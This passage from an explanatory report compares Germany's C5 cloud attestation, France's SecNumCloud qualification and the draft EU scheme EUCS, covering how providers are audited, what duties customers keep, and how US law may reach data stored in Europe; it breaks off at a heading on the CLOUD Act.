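# European cloud certification and foreign jurisdiction: BSI C5, SecNumCloud and the EUCS sovereignty dispute

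## What do cloud security certificates cover, and where does jurisdiction come in?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage or software over a network from a company that runs them in its own data centres. Many companies, hospitals and ministries now rent instead of buying machines, and in Europe they mostly rent from American firms. *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, reports that the three "hyperscalers" (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) had 65% of the European market for cloud infrastructure in 2024. European providers had 15%, and their share was shrinking.

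Few customers can inspect a cloud provider's data centre themselves, so they rely on a report, approval or certificate from someone who has. Germany's scheme for this is C5, France's is SecNumCloud, and the EU has been drafting a common scheme, EUCS, since 2020. All three cover ordinary security. The dispute is over whether these documents should also show that no government outside the EU can compel access to the data.

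This also affects AI companies and their customers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that large models usually need cloud computing for training and can run in the cloud afterwards. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are then stored on the cloud provider's machines, and anyone who copies them can use them to run the model.

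### Who secures what

Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US standards institute, distinguished three service models, and European agencies still work with them:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS).** The customer rents raw computing power and storage, typically as virtual machines, and installs the operating system itself.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS).** The provider runs the operating system as well, and the customer builds and runs its own applications on top.
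- **Software as a service (SaaS).** The customer rents a finished application, such as email or videoconferencing, and can change little beyond a few settings.

The French agency adds a fourth service model, containers as a service, in which the customer supplies an application packaged with the libraries it needs and the provider runs the underlying system.

The service models matter for security because nobody can secure a layer they don't control. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), the French rulebook, includes a diagram of a cloud service in eleven layers, from storage, network and physical machines at the bottom to the customer's data, settings and daily use at the top. The provider controls the lower layers, and it controls more of them in a software service than in an infrastructure service. A customer that rents a virtual machine and never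 patches it can lose its data even if the provider runs the cloud well. With rented email, the provider does the patching, but the customer still decides who gets an account.

Under the French scheme, the provider is always responsible for the administrators of the underlying infrastructure, while the service agreement specifies which side supplies the system, network and security administrators. If the customer runs its own system for user accounts and access rights, the French rules do not cover that system. ANSSI also warns customers that the rules give them only contractual promises, not a strong technical guarantee, that the provider will not look at their data. Customers who want such a guarantee have to encrypt the data and keep control of the encryption. This is a surprisingly large responsibility to leave to customers in a scheme with a reputation for strictness, and it affects what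 a provider could hand over.

ANSSI reports that leaving customers to write security into their own contracts reached its limits. Cloud services come as finished packages, so a single customer has little room to negotiate, and it is hard to get every customer to run regular audits. A common rulebook and a single check can serve all customers.

### Attestation, qualification and certification

People tend to call all three kinds of proof "certificates". They differ in who stands behind them.

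Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published C5 in 2016. A C5 *attestation* is an auditor's report on a cloud provider's controls. The provider chooses and hires the auditor, often a firm of certified public accountants, who describes the provider's security measures and how they were tested. The BSI's *C5 introduction* states that the agency does not select the auditors or check their reports, and no German authority approves the service. The customer should order the report every year, read it, and decide whether a baseline level of security is enough for its purposes.

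In France the state does approve the service. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, describes *qualification* as the French state's recommendation of products or services that the agency has tested and approved (*Qualification of solutions*, 2022). ANSSI's *Processus de qualification d'un service* (2017) sets out four milestones: the agency accepts the application, then the evaluation plan, then the evaluation work, and finally its director general decides on qualification. An approved evaluation centre usually does the testing, at the provider's expense. Qualification lasts three years at most, and ANSSI can withdraw it earlier.

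An ANSSI qualification covers both a service's robustness against attack and trust in its supplier. ANSSI uses "trust" to mean that the people and firms behind a service behave in a way compatible with supplying the state and operators of vital infrastructure. Suppliers must tell the agency when their owner or legal structure changes. So the French state was already judging suppliers as well as services when it added rules on foreign law to SecNumCloud in March 2022. Those rules fit more naturally into this procedure than into an accountant's report on controls.

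Qualification applies to a particular service, and a qualified provider can also sell unqualified ones. ANSSI therefore advises customers to make sure the service agreement states that the service they are buying is qualified, even if they chose the provider from the official catalogue.

EU cybersecurity certification is based on the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts a candidate scheme with outside experts and national authorities. The European Commission may then adopt it as binding rules for issuing certificates, and independent assessment bodies check services against those rules. A European scheme can replace national schemes that cover the same ground, so France had reason to care what EUCS would contain. ENISA published the first draft of EUCS in December 2020. The final draft was still pending in February 2026, according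 to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

| | C5 | SecNumCloud | EUCS (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency behind the rules | BSI (Germany) | ANSSI (France) | ENISA (EU) |
| Kind of proof | Attestation | Qualification | Certification |
| Who checks the service | Auditor of the provider's choice | Usually an evaluation centre with ANSSI's approval | Independent assessment body |
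| Who issues the proof | The auditor | ANSSI | The assessment body; at the top level, public authorities too |
| Voluntary? | Yes, but German rules demand it in some sectors | Yes, but state bodies need it for sensitive data | Yes, unless EU or national law makes it compulsory |
| Foreign law | Provider must disclose its exposure | Provider must meet conditions meant to keep foreign law out | Drafts have differed |

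Certification that the table lists as voluntary can become compulsory under other rules. German law requires a C5 attestation for certain health data in the cloud, and since July 2025 this must be the more demanding "Type 2", as Rödl & Partner (2025) explain. German federal agencies must also choose external clouds that meet C5. In France, the government's cloud doctrine obliges administrations to put sensitive data on SecNumCloud services, according to ANSSI's leaflet *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud*. Under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the security of essential sectors, member states may require certain organisations to use only providers with the highest EUCS level. A provider without the required certificate or attestation can still sell to most private companies in the EU, but it loses some of the customers with the most sensitive data.

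### What the three assurance levels measure

The Cybersecurity Act lets a certification scheme use up to three assurance levels: "basic", "substantial" and "high". Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker and a depth of testing.

The "basic" level aims to minimise the known basic risks of incidents and attacks, and the evaluator must at least review the technical documentation. A scheme may also let providers assess themselves at this level and issue their own statement of conformity. The "substantial" level covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources. The evaluator must check that the service has no publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether its security functions work. The "high" level covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, so it adds penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

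All of this concerns attackers, but a provider that passed every penetration test at "high" could still hand over a customer's files if a court in its home country ordered it to. The Act's security objectives include protecting data against "unauthorised" access or disclosure, so whether this counts as a security failure depends on how one reads that word. The disclosure is lawful where the court sits, but the customer never authorised it. Much of the later dispute over EUCS is about whether a security certificate should cover this kind of risk at all.

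### Four questions about jurisdiction

Debates about "sovereign" clouds often run together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Where does the data sit?
2. Who operates the service, and from where?
3. Who owns the provider?
4. Whose courts and authorities can give it orders?

A hospital might keep patient files in a Frankfurt data centre under a contract with the German subsidiary of an American cloud provider. The subsidiary operates the service, perhaps with help from support engineers elsewhere. German courts can give the subsidiary orders, but American courts may also be able to obtain the data through the parent company. Bômont lists the CLOUD Act among the US laws that apply to American providers and make it easier for the government to obtain data. Such laws are *extraterritorial*, meaning that they bind a company under the state's jurisdiction even for data it holds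 abroad. How far they reach in a case like this depends on the details, including whether the parent has any technical means of accessing the files.

If the hospital moves its files from Frankfurt to Paris, the data's location changes, but the subsidiary still has an American parent. The same is true if the subsidiary replaces its overseas support engineers with staff in Germany. If a German investor buys the whole subsidiary, the owner becomes European, but the company may still run on the American firm's software. If that firm keeps remote access to the systems, somebody within reach of an American court can still get at the data. A rule that data must stay in the EU can therefore leave it within reach of foreign courts. The Commission reached a similar view when it asked ENISA to go beyond data location at the highest EUCS level. Bômont reads that request as a recognition that storing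 data in Europe does not by itself protect it from foreign intelligence services.

SecNumCloud has separate rules for each of the first three questions, and together they are meant to settle the fourth. Providers must store and process customer data in the EU and administer the service from there. Support staff may work outside the EU if the provider lists what they can do and controls their access from within the EU. The provider must have its seat in the EU, and SecNumCloud caps how much of it non-EU companies may own. ANSSI also covers the case of the German investor by requiring that a supplier under non-EU control be technically unable to obtain the data.

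The BSI handles the same subject through disclosure. The first edition of its *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)* already had items on jurisdiction, on where the provider stores, processes and backs up data, and on the authorities' powers to investigate and demand disclosure. The law firm Orrick notes in *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026) that C5 neither requires providers to keep data in a particular country nor excludes non-European ones. In the Frankfurt example, a C5 report should help the hospital find out that American law may be an issue, and the hospital would decide whether to accept that. The same service would not qualify for SecNumCloud, at least under that ownership.

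France and Germany do not treat their cloud security credentials as interchangeable. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the French government said that any Amazon Web Services offer would have to be evaluated against SecNumCloud 3.2 to qualify in France, including on protection from non-EU law. It added that remarks by the BSI's president did not bind France and that the German scheme uses a different evaluation system.

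### Few countries have sovereignty rules

France is in a minority here. Cullen International (2026), a firm that tracks regulation, surveyed cloud certification and qualification schemes in 19 EU countries and in April 2026 reported sovereignty or data residency requirements in five of them: the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Poland and Slovakia. Even that count may overstate how common sovereignty requirements are, because data residency answers only the first of the four questions, and a country can be on the list without any rule about owners or foreign courts. The survey also leaves out eight member states.

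The five use different models. Some rules limit the shares non-EU companies may hold, some require a seat or central administration in the EU, and some require legal independence from third countries. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, providers need an authorisation from the competent authority before they can serve public administrations, whereas France bases its scheme on a security certification. Some countries' schemes bind only administrations with sensitive or critical data, while others bind all administrations and set stricter levels for more sensitive information.

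A country's own rules also don't reliably indicate what it wanted from the EU. Poland is one of the five, yet in 2022 it and six other governments signed a joint paper opposing a sovereignty requirement in EUCS. Germany, whose C5 has no such requirement, sided with France at first.

The Commission now proposes to address technical risks and sovereignty in separate laws. Under its January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act, certification schemes would address only technical risks, Cullen International reports. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, would cover sovereignty, with a single EU-wide framework for cloud services (European Commission, 2026).

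## What does a C5 report prove?

A C5 report is evidence that a provider's own controls met the BSI's criteria, either on a particular day or over a past period. A control is any measure that makes an unwanted event less likely or detects it afterwards, such as a procedure for withdrawing employees' access rights when they leave. C5 covers security, and the BSI has put its sovereignty criteria into a separate catalogue, C3A, which builds on C5. Germany thus already separates security from sovereignty, much as the Commission now proposes for the EU.

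### How the audit works

The BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) groups its criteria into 17 domains, including staff, buildings, encryption and incident handling. Most criteria set a goal, and the provider decides how to reach it. In 2020 the BSI replaced "requirements" in the German title with "criteria" because providers rarely copied C5's wording into their own rules. In practice, auditors were checking whether a provider's existing controls reached the level that C5 describes.

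Every C5 audit must cover the *basic criteria*, which set the minimum for data with normal protection needs. The provider decides whether to include the *additional criteria*, which set stricter requirements for customers with greater needs. For example, one basic criterion requires the provider to manage information security in line with the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and the matching additional criterion requires a valid certificate to prove it. Two C5 reports can therefore differ quite a bit in what the auditor examined, so the customer has to check which criteria each report covers.

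The audit usually starts with a *system description*, which the provider writes itself. It covers the service and its components, the controls and the criteria they relate to, the work that other companies do for the provider, and the measures the provider expects its customers to take. It also states the provider's jurisdiction and where customer data is held. If the provider thinks a criterion does not apply to its service, it must explain why, and the auditor decides whether the explanation is sound. Management then signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. Since 2020, a provider that has not documented its controls well enough can choose a "direct" audit instead, in which the auditor gathers the information from interviews and records.

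Auditors work under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial information. The standard allows "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and the BSI expects reasonable assurance, the higher of the two. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, and every report has a passage on the inherent limits of controls.

In a *Type 1* audit, the auditor judges whether the description is fair and whether suitable controls were in place on a given date. In a *Type 2* audit, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. The first edition of C5, the BSI's *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, normally required a period of twelve months and never less than six, except in justified cases such as a newly founded provider. For example, a Type 1 auditor can confirm that the provider has a procedure for departing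 employees and that it would work if followed, but only a Type 2 audit can show whether people followed it. The BSI therefore accepts Type 1 for a service's first audit, but never several times in a row.

The system description for a Type 2 audit must also cover significant incidents for which the provider was responsible, such as missed availability commitments and unauthorised access to customer data by outsiders. An incident typically counts as significant if it affected several customers and the provider informed them or the public, so the description could omit a break-in that affected only one customer.

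A *deviation* is an auditor's finding that a control did not work as it should. The auditor asks management about the cause, looks at how the provider reacted, and checks whether another control made up for the failure. If one did, the criterion can still count as met. If not, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion, which means adding a stated exception to the report's overall verdict. The provider must also add when it will have fixed the problem and whether the same deviation appeared in an earlier report, but the auditor does not check these additions. A report with a favourable opinion can therefore still contain deviations. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss them, because they appear later in the report, alongside the controls, tests and results for each criterion.

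The BSI doesn't select the auditors or check their reports, and it can't give them instructions during the audit. The auditor's client is the provider, not the provider's customers, and the report must mention any agreement between auditor and provider about the auditor's liability. The BSI's president at the time defended this arrangement in the preface to the 2020 edition, arguing that cloud services are mostly global and that a national authority could hardly audit them alone. That is a fair point, but the quality of a report therefore depends on the auditor's professional duties and on customers who read it closely.

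### What C5 says about government requests

The disclosure items of the 2016 edition came without rules for what providers should do when an authority demanded data. The 2020 edition added such rules, in a new domain with four basic criteria:

- INQ-01 (legal review): qualified staff assess each request and establish whether the authority has an applicable and valid legal basis.
- INQ-02 (notice): the provider informs the affected customers without delay, unless the law behind the request forbids it or there are clear signs of illegal activity connected with the use of the service.
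- INQ-03 (conditions for disclosure): the provider gives access only if the review found a valid legal basis and an obligation to comply.
- INQ-04 (limits): the authority sees only the data that the request concerns. If the provider can't separate these cleanly, it anonymises or pseudonymises the data so that the authority can link them only to customers under investigation.

A provider that follows these criteria won't hand over files after an informal phone call or open a whole database to investigators who are entitled to one account. But a "valid legal basis" need not be German or European. In its notes on a related disclosure item, the BSI says legal bases differ by region and gives the American CLOUD Act and China's Cyber Security Law as examples.

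Suppose an American authority obtains a valid order for the patient files of the Frankfurt hospital in the earlier example, together with a ban on telling the hospital. The provider's lawyers review the order and conclude that the provider must comply. The provider doesn't tell the hospital, because the law forbids it, and releases only the files the order covers. It has met all four criteria, and the auditor would have no deviation to record. C5 gives no immunity from such an order, and the hospital can't ask for a stricter version because the BSI wrote no additional criteria for this domain.

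The hospital can at least find out beforehand how the provider would act. The related disclosure item, BC-05, requires the provider to describe how it verifies requests, how it involves customers and whether they can object. The provider must also state whether it can decrypt customers' encrypted data and how it would use that ability in response to a request. The statement about decryption is probably the most useful part of the description for a customer worried about foreign courts, because a provider that cannot decrypt the files can only hand them over in encrypted form. BC-05 covers procedures, though, and a provider can satisfy it without disclosing how many requests it received or granted.

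### When the provider rents from another provider

Many software providers don't own a data centre and run their service on another company's cloud. Under C5, a supplier counts as a subprovider if its work is likely to matter to customers and the provider can't meet the criteria without controls on the supplier's side. A data centre operator normally counts, but a cleaning company normally doesn't.

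The provider chooses how the audit deals with subproviders. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also examines the subprovider's controls. Under the *carve-out method*, the auditor leaves those controls out and examines only how the provider monitors them. The easiest way to monitor a subprovider is to obtain its own C5 report, and the system description must state whether one is available.

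For example, the Bonn company CenterDevice sells online document management software that runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Frankfurt. AWS had its own Type 2 report under the 2016 catalogue, and CenterDevice's auditor excluded AWS's controls from the CenterDevice audit (a "carve-out"). The auditor could therefore confirm, without testing any controls at AWS, that CenterDevice monitored AWS. A customer who wants evidence about the data centre also needs the AWS report.

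CenterDevice was also the test case in the BSI's *C5:2020* (2020), a study of whether smaller software providers could cope with the revised catalogue. Staff from the audit firm PwC compared the controls CenterDevice had set up for the 2016 edition with the 121 basic criteria in the October 2019 draft of the new one. They then checked their assessment in interviews and against sample records. The existing controls met 79 criteria, partly met 34 and did not meet 5. Another 3 did not apply. This left CenterDevice with nothing to do for 82 criteria, or 68%.

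Of the 34 partly met criteria, 16 were new in the draft, and most of these concerned product security or government requests. A provider could therefore complete a Type 2 audit under the 2016 edition and still have incomplete procedures for handling government requests. This is some evidence that the INQ criteria require more than providers were already doing.

Five of the 39 partly met or unmet criteria needed further controls at AWS. Since the AWS report followed the 2016 edition, it could not show whether AWS already had them. CenterDevice could ask AWS for this information. But if a control was missing, AWS would have to add it, and a small software company has little power to make a hyperscaler do that.

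The BSI concluded that small and medium-sized software providers can meet the new criteria. That seems plausible, but the study covers one company, and the BSI warns against assuming that the results apply to others. Because the PwC staff had helped write the draft and had audited CenterDevice that same year, they could finish the assessment in two working days. That figure does not show how much it would cost to close the 39 gaps or to do the audit itself.

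Carving out a subprovider also makes jurisdiction harder to see. CenterDevice is a German company, but its customers' documents are stored by an American-owned one. In the 2020 edition, the minimum information about a subprovider includes where it processes data, how heavily the provider depends on it and whether it has a C5 report, but not which law it is subject to. A customer who sees a German provider and a Frankfurt data centre could easily overlook the American subprovider.

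### What changes with C5:2026

The BSI published the third edition on 7 April 2026. It has 168 criteria, again in 17 domains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). Part of the growth comes from finer detail. The audit firm KPMG counts 14 controls on managing encryption keys, up from two in the 2020 edition. The BSI has also split the criteria into sub-criteria, which should make it easier to see which part of a criterion a provider failed. Additional criteria now come in two kinds, those that tighten a basic criterion and those that add further requirements.

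The new edition includes the security requirements of the draft EUCS at the "substantial" level. This is a small change of direction, because ENISA had derived those requirements from C5:2020. Including them should help a provider with a C5 report obtain an EU certificate at that level, if the EU ever adopts the scheme. The same can't be assumed for the "high" level, where the dispute over foreign law arose.

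The BSI still requires only disclosure on jurisdiction, but providers must now disclose which law they and their parent companies are subject to, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. In the 2020 edition, the item on jurisdiction mentioned only the provider's own. The Frankfurt hospital would no longer have to work out for itself that its provider's American parent might matter. CenterDevice's customers gain less from this change, since AWS is CenterDevice's supplier and not its parent.

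Among the new technical topics, *confidential computing* is the most relevant to foreign orders. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on them. Confidential computing does that work in a sealed-off area of the hardware, so that whoever runs the machine can't look inside. KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the new criteria, lists technical safeguards that keep the provider itself away from customers' data and keys. Customers must also be able to check remotely which code is running in the sealed area. The catalogue grades these checks from weak, where the provider manages them, to very strong, where the customer verifies everything in a fully trusted environment. The grade matters because customers gain little if they have to rely on the provider to confirm that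 it can't see their data.

*Post-quantum cryptography* means encryption that should withstand quantum computers, which may one day break methods common today. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it if such computers arrive. According to KolTEQ's summary, providers must list their cryptographic methods, plan the move to resistant ones, combine old and new methods in the meantime and review the threat every year.

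The criteria on *containers*, the packaged applications that many cloud services consist of, cover them from creation to removal. Providers must sign container images cryptographically, scan them for vulnerabilities and restrict access to the machines that run them. They must also keep customers' data apart. Where customers share hardware, a flaw in this *client separation* could let one customer read another's files. The 2016 edition already required providers to separate customers' data in shared resources, and the BSI has now added more criteria on this.

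The *supply chain* criteria bear on cases like CenterDevice's. Providers must keep a directory of the companies they rely on and tell customers about subcontractors that process their data. Those companies may not access customer data unless a risk assessment justifies it and the customer has agreed. A provider that depends very heavily on a supplier, such as a data centre operator, needs a plan for leaving. Providers must also approve updates from suppliers of software components before the updates enter their systems. The new edition introduces software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. A customer should therefore learn more about the companies behind its provider, but nobody can tell from a plan for leaving AWS how long the move would take or what it would cost.

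Sources differ slightly on when the new edition takes effect. Digital Policy Alert reports that it applies to audit engagements that begin on or after 1 June 2027, while KPMG refers to assessment periods from that date. The difference could matter for a Type 2 audit. An audit that begins in July 2027 and covers the previous twelve months falls under the new edition by Digital Policy Alert's wording, but apparently not by KPMG's. Providers may switch earlier, so for a while customers will see reports under both editions, and each report has to name the one it follows.

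### Where C5 is compulsory

The healthcare rule, which has required a Type 2 report since July 2025, comes from section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code (SGB V) and the country's Digital Act, as Rödl & Partner explain. In other sectors, the pressure to have a C5 report is often less formal. heise online reports that C5 is often considered decisive in banking and digital financial services and for passport photos. It adds that the effort and cost of an audit still favour established companies, whereas the BSI was more optimistic after the CenterDevice study.

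The Type 2 rule can delay new services, including those that providers market as sovereign. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with data centres that are all in the EU and separate from its other regions. AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* says the C5 report for this cloud attests that the controls are suitably designed to meet the basic and additional criteria. A Type 1 audit establishes this, and it is normal for a new service. But a German hospital could not put patient data there on the basis of that report alone.

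## What does C5 leave to the customer?

A customer can lose data because it never closed a former employee's account, even if its cloud provider completed the C5 audit without deviations. The 2020 edition of C5 addresses this with *corresponding customer criteria*, which describe what the customer has to do for the provider's controls to achieve their purpose. In the preface, the BSI's president singled them out as one of two changes deserving special mention.

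### Where the customer criteria are

Each criterion in the catalogue consists of a basic criterion, any additional criterion, and supplementary information, in that order. Customer criteria, where they exist, appear in the supplementary information, between the explanatory notes and advice on automated checks. Only basic and additional criteria count as "C5 criteria", so an auditor can't fail a provider because its customers neglect their part.

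For many criteria, the customer field contains only a dash. The first three domains deal with how the provider organises security, writes its policies and manages its staff, and only one of their 16 criteria comes with a customer criterion. That makes sense, since a customer can't do much about how a provider vets job applicants.

The exception is OIS-03, which requires the provider to document where its work meets that of customers and subproviders, and how they should all handle vulnerabilities, security incidents and disruptions. The customer needs internal rules that cover its agreed responsibilities, its duties to cooperate and the channels for reporting incidents. In practice, the Frankfurt hospital and its provider must each know whom to contact at the other about a problem.

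Other parts of the catalogue also contain tasks for customers:

- **Updates.** The introductory chapter gives patching a rented machine's operating system as a typical task for the customer.
- **Exceptions.** A provider may depart from its own security policies, for example because a component lacks the necessary settings. SP-03 regulates such exceptions and has a dash in the customer field, but the notes above it suggest that customers find out about the exceptions and assess the risk for themselves.
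- **Recovery.** BC-03 requires the provider to tell customers, when they need to know, the longest outage and the greatest loss of data it plans for in an emergency. The customer has to work out whether its own business could cope with that.
- **Identities.** The domain on identities and access rights covers the provider's own users, mostly administrators with far-reaching rights. For the customer's users, the provider must offer suitable ways to log in and to restrict access, under the separate domain on product security. The customer has to use them.

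A hospital that read only the fields marked for customers would miss the first three of these tasks.

The 2025 draft of the new edition changes the customer criteria's place in the scheme. According to the consultancy adesso, the draft calls them "Complementary Customer Criteria" and lists them with the two new kinds of additional criteria, as supplements to the basic criteria. They still describe the customer's duties to cooperate. Some of the new provider criteria in C5:2026 also create work for customers. KolTEQ reports that subcontractors need the customer's permission to access data, so the customer has to decide on such requests. The remote checks for confidential computing are also of little use unless the customer runs them.

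### The condition in the auditor's conclusion

The customer criteria in the catalogue are general because the BSI wrote them for every kind of cloud service. In the system description of the C5 report, the provider must list the more specific *corresponding controls*, meaning the customer measures it assumed when designing its own. The catalogue's customer criteria help the provider draw up this list, the auditor judge whether it is adequate, and customers understand it.

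Where the provider has assumed that customers operate such a control, the criterion is met only if both sides' controls are in place. The auditor examines the provider's controls but, on the customer's side, judges only whether the provider has described the necessary controls properly. The auditor's conclusion that the criterion was met therefore holds only if customers had the listed controls in place.

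To determine whether its patient files were safe, the hospital needs both the auditor's conclusion and evidence that it met its own security responsibilities. The C5 report contains no such evidence, because C5 audits do not cover customers. It could hardly include any, since the same report goes to all of the provider's customers, and some will have met their responsibilities while others will not.

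Suppose the auditor checks a sample of the provider's former administrators and finds that the provider closed all their accounts on time. Meanwhile, the hospital leaves a former doctor's account open, and the doctor logs in and copies patient files. The auditor has no deviation to record, and the favourable opinion is still correct, because the failed control was the hospital's.

The same kind of condition appears in auditing outside C5. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/TS 18072:2025* (2025) summarises a European specification for the bodies that would certify cloud services, and it includes "Complementary User Entity Controls", the auditors' term for controls the customer must operate. Customers would therefore still need their own controls when using a service with an EU certificate.

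### A health-software company on rented machines

The table uses a hypothetical company that sells patient-record software to medical practices and runs it on virtual machines rented from a large cloud provider. The provider's duties follow the aims that C5:2020 sets for the relevant domains. The company's duties are typical for rented infrastructure, but in a real case the list in the provider's system description would determine them.

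| Control | Cloud provider's duty | Software company's duty | If the company omits its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Control its own administrators' access; offer secure login and access rights | Give staff only the rights they need; close the accounts of people who leave | A former employee logs in with a valid password and reads patient records |
| Encryption keys | Follow a policy on encryption and key management | Decide which data to encrypt with its own keys, and store those keys safely | The key lies next to the data, and whoever copies the machine's disk can read everything |
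| Logs | Record and monitor events on its own systems; offer logging functions | Switch on logging in its virtual machines and software, and check the logs | An intruder stays unnoticed, and nobody can tell which patients are affected |
| Backups | Back up data and test restoring them, as agreed | Make sure the agreement covers its databases and is frequent enough; test restoring the whole application | A faulty update deletes records, and the last usable copy is a week old or doesn't exist |
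| Incident contacts | Document and communicate how both sides report incidents | Name a contact who is always reachable, and decide who informs the practices | The provider's warning goes to an unread mailbox |

In all five cases, the provider could have met every C5 requirement, and its report would look the same whether or not the customer did its part.

The row on encryption keys also matters for foreign orders. C5 requires the provider to disclose whether it can decrypt customers' data, but the company must decide what to do with that information. Keeping the keys out of the provider's reach protects stored records, but not records that the virtual machine has decrypted for processing.

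The software company is both a customer of the cloud provider and a provider to the medical practices, much like CenterDevice. If it obtains its own C5 report, a different auditor examines how it manages accounts, logs and backups, which covers part of the condition in the first report. But however many C5 reports there are along the chain, none covers the final customer's duties. Here, no C5 auditor checks whether the practices do their part, such as closing the account of a receptionist who leaves.

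### Is the split too general?

C5's division of duties is written for every kind of cloud service, so it may be too general for any real one. OIS-03 requires customers to use "suitable" controls and to define their rules "appropriately", which does not tell the software company which settings to change. The BSI concedes that its customer criteria are neither exhaustive nor valid for all cloud services, and says they are meant to show where customers *may* have duties. The system description, too, only has to be transparent enough for customers in general, and need not cover every point that an individual customer considers important.

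C5 is meant as a baseline, not as a replacement for the customer's own risk assessment. BSI's introduction to C5 calls that assessment crucial and recommends the C5 report as a foundation for it. The agency's web page on the scheme, *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*, presents C5 as a guide to selecting a provider. A more detailed list for customers would go out of date quickly and would be wrong for many services. The details belong in the provider's documentation, and C5's product security domain requires providers to give customers up-to-date information on secure configuration and known vulnerabilities.

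This defence of the catalogue is good, but it works better for some customers than for others. C5 assumes an expert reader. For example, the provider has to tailor its information on jurisdiction and government requests to the needs of knowledgeable staff in IT, compliance or internal audit. A medical practice with four employees probably doesn't have such staff, but it has the same duty to close old accounts as a large hospital that does.

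The provider also writes the specific list, and it has some incentive to assign many controls to its customers because it then doesn't have to operate those controls itself. The auditor checks whether the list is adequate, which should limit this, but customers have good reason to read the list before they sign a contract.

### How to read a report

The BSI publishes a guide with a checklist for evaluating C5 reports. According to the agency's draft minimum standard for federal bodies, the guide helps readers record the provider's controls and test results, set up their own controls and judge the remaining risk.

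The company should start with the report's scope. The provider may sell many services, so the company has to check that the system description includes the virtual machines it rents and the data centre they run in. It should also look at which criteria the provider declared inapplicable, and why. If one report ends in September and the next begins in January, the company has no evidence for the three months in between, and a single report can't show how the provider will behave next year. The BSI therefore advises customers to make compliance with the criteria part of the contract, especially if they depend on the additional criteria.

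Next, it should separate what the auditor examined from what the provider added. A report can end with an optional section of other information from the provider's management, which the auditor's opinion does not cover. Providers may give availability and recovery figures there, such as the 99.982% availability expected of a data centre in the industry's "Tier III" class, which allows up to 1.6 hours of outage a year.

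For each deviation, the company has to ask whether it relies on the control that failed and whether it can make up for the failure itself. If the provider failed to test its backups, the company could keep a second copy elsewhere. If the provider was slow to withdraw its administrators' access rights, the company's own encryption might limit the damage. The company should also check who discovered the deviation. If the provider did, the report must include when and how, and the discovery is at least some sign that the provider's internal monitoring works.

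If the audit left out a subprovider's controls, the software company also needs the subprovider's report. That report lists customer controls too, but the "customer" there is the cloud provider, so the software company has to ask the provider whether it carried them out. This should become a little easier under C5:2026, because KPMG says reports will have to show in detail how subcontractors are involved and how the provider dealt with deviations.

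Finally, the company should make one person responsible for each control on the provider's list of customer controls. It can then compare the list with the customer criteria in the catalogue, in case the provider omitted any. heise online reports that the BSI plans a machine-readable version of the new catalogue, which might reduce the copying.

### What federal authorities have to do

The BSI sets minimum standards for the IT security of German federal bodies. In November 2020, it sent the ministries a draft revision of its 2017 standard on external cloud services. Under the draft, an authority *must* set up the customer controls listed in the C5 report and *should* also take into account the customer criteria in the catalogue.

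"Should" means that the authority has to comply unless there are good reasons against it in the particular case, and an auditor must be able to check those reasons. The customer may therefore be checked, but under the rules for the federal administration and not as part of the C5 audit. The stricter rule applies to the provider's specific list, which is sensible because the C5 auditor's conclusion depends on the controls in that list.

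Before signing, the authority must evaluate the provider's evidence, including the duties that evidence places on the customer. While the authority uses the service, the reports must cover the whole period without gaps. If it finds risks that the basic criteria don't cover, it has to set additional requirements, transfer the risks or accept them. It should normally secure the right to audit the provider. If the provider has no C5 report, the authority must have the right to commission a C5 audit.

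The draft also goes further than C5 on access by foreign governments. It requires the authority to specify in the contract every location where its data will be processed, and to consider the risk that foreign intelligence services or investigators could gain access there. The authority must also obtain the provider's assurance that the data will not be subject to foreign disclosure duties or investigative powers. C5 requires the provider only to disclose information on this point, so the authority has to get the stricter condition into the contract itself. A provider with an American parent could sign such an assurance, but it would not bind an American court. If the court ordered the provider to hand over the data and the provider complied, the authority might have a claim for breach of contract, but the data would already have been handed over.

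## When can foreign law reach data held in Europe?

American authorities can use two main laws to make a provider hand over data held in Europe. Criminal investigators use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress amended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act. Intelligence agencies use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Both laws depend mainly on whether a company within reach of American courts controls the data, and an assurance in a customer's contract doesn't bind those courts. Disclosures of European business and government data seem to be rare, though there is little public evidence.

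The German interior ministry asked legal scholars at the University of Cologne how far these powers extend. Their March 2025 opinion became public through a freedom-of-information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. The scholars think the powers reach very far, but some steps in their reasoning are more certain than others.

### The CLOUD Act

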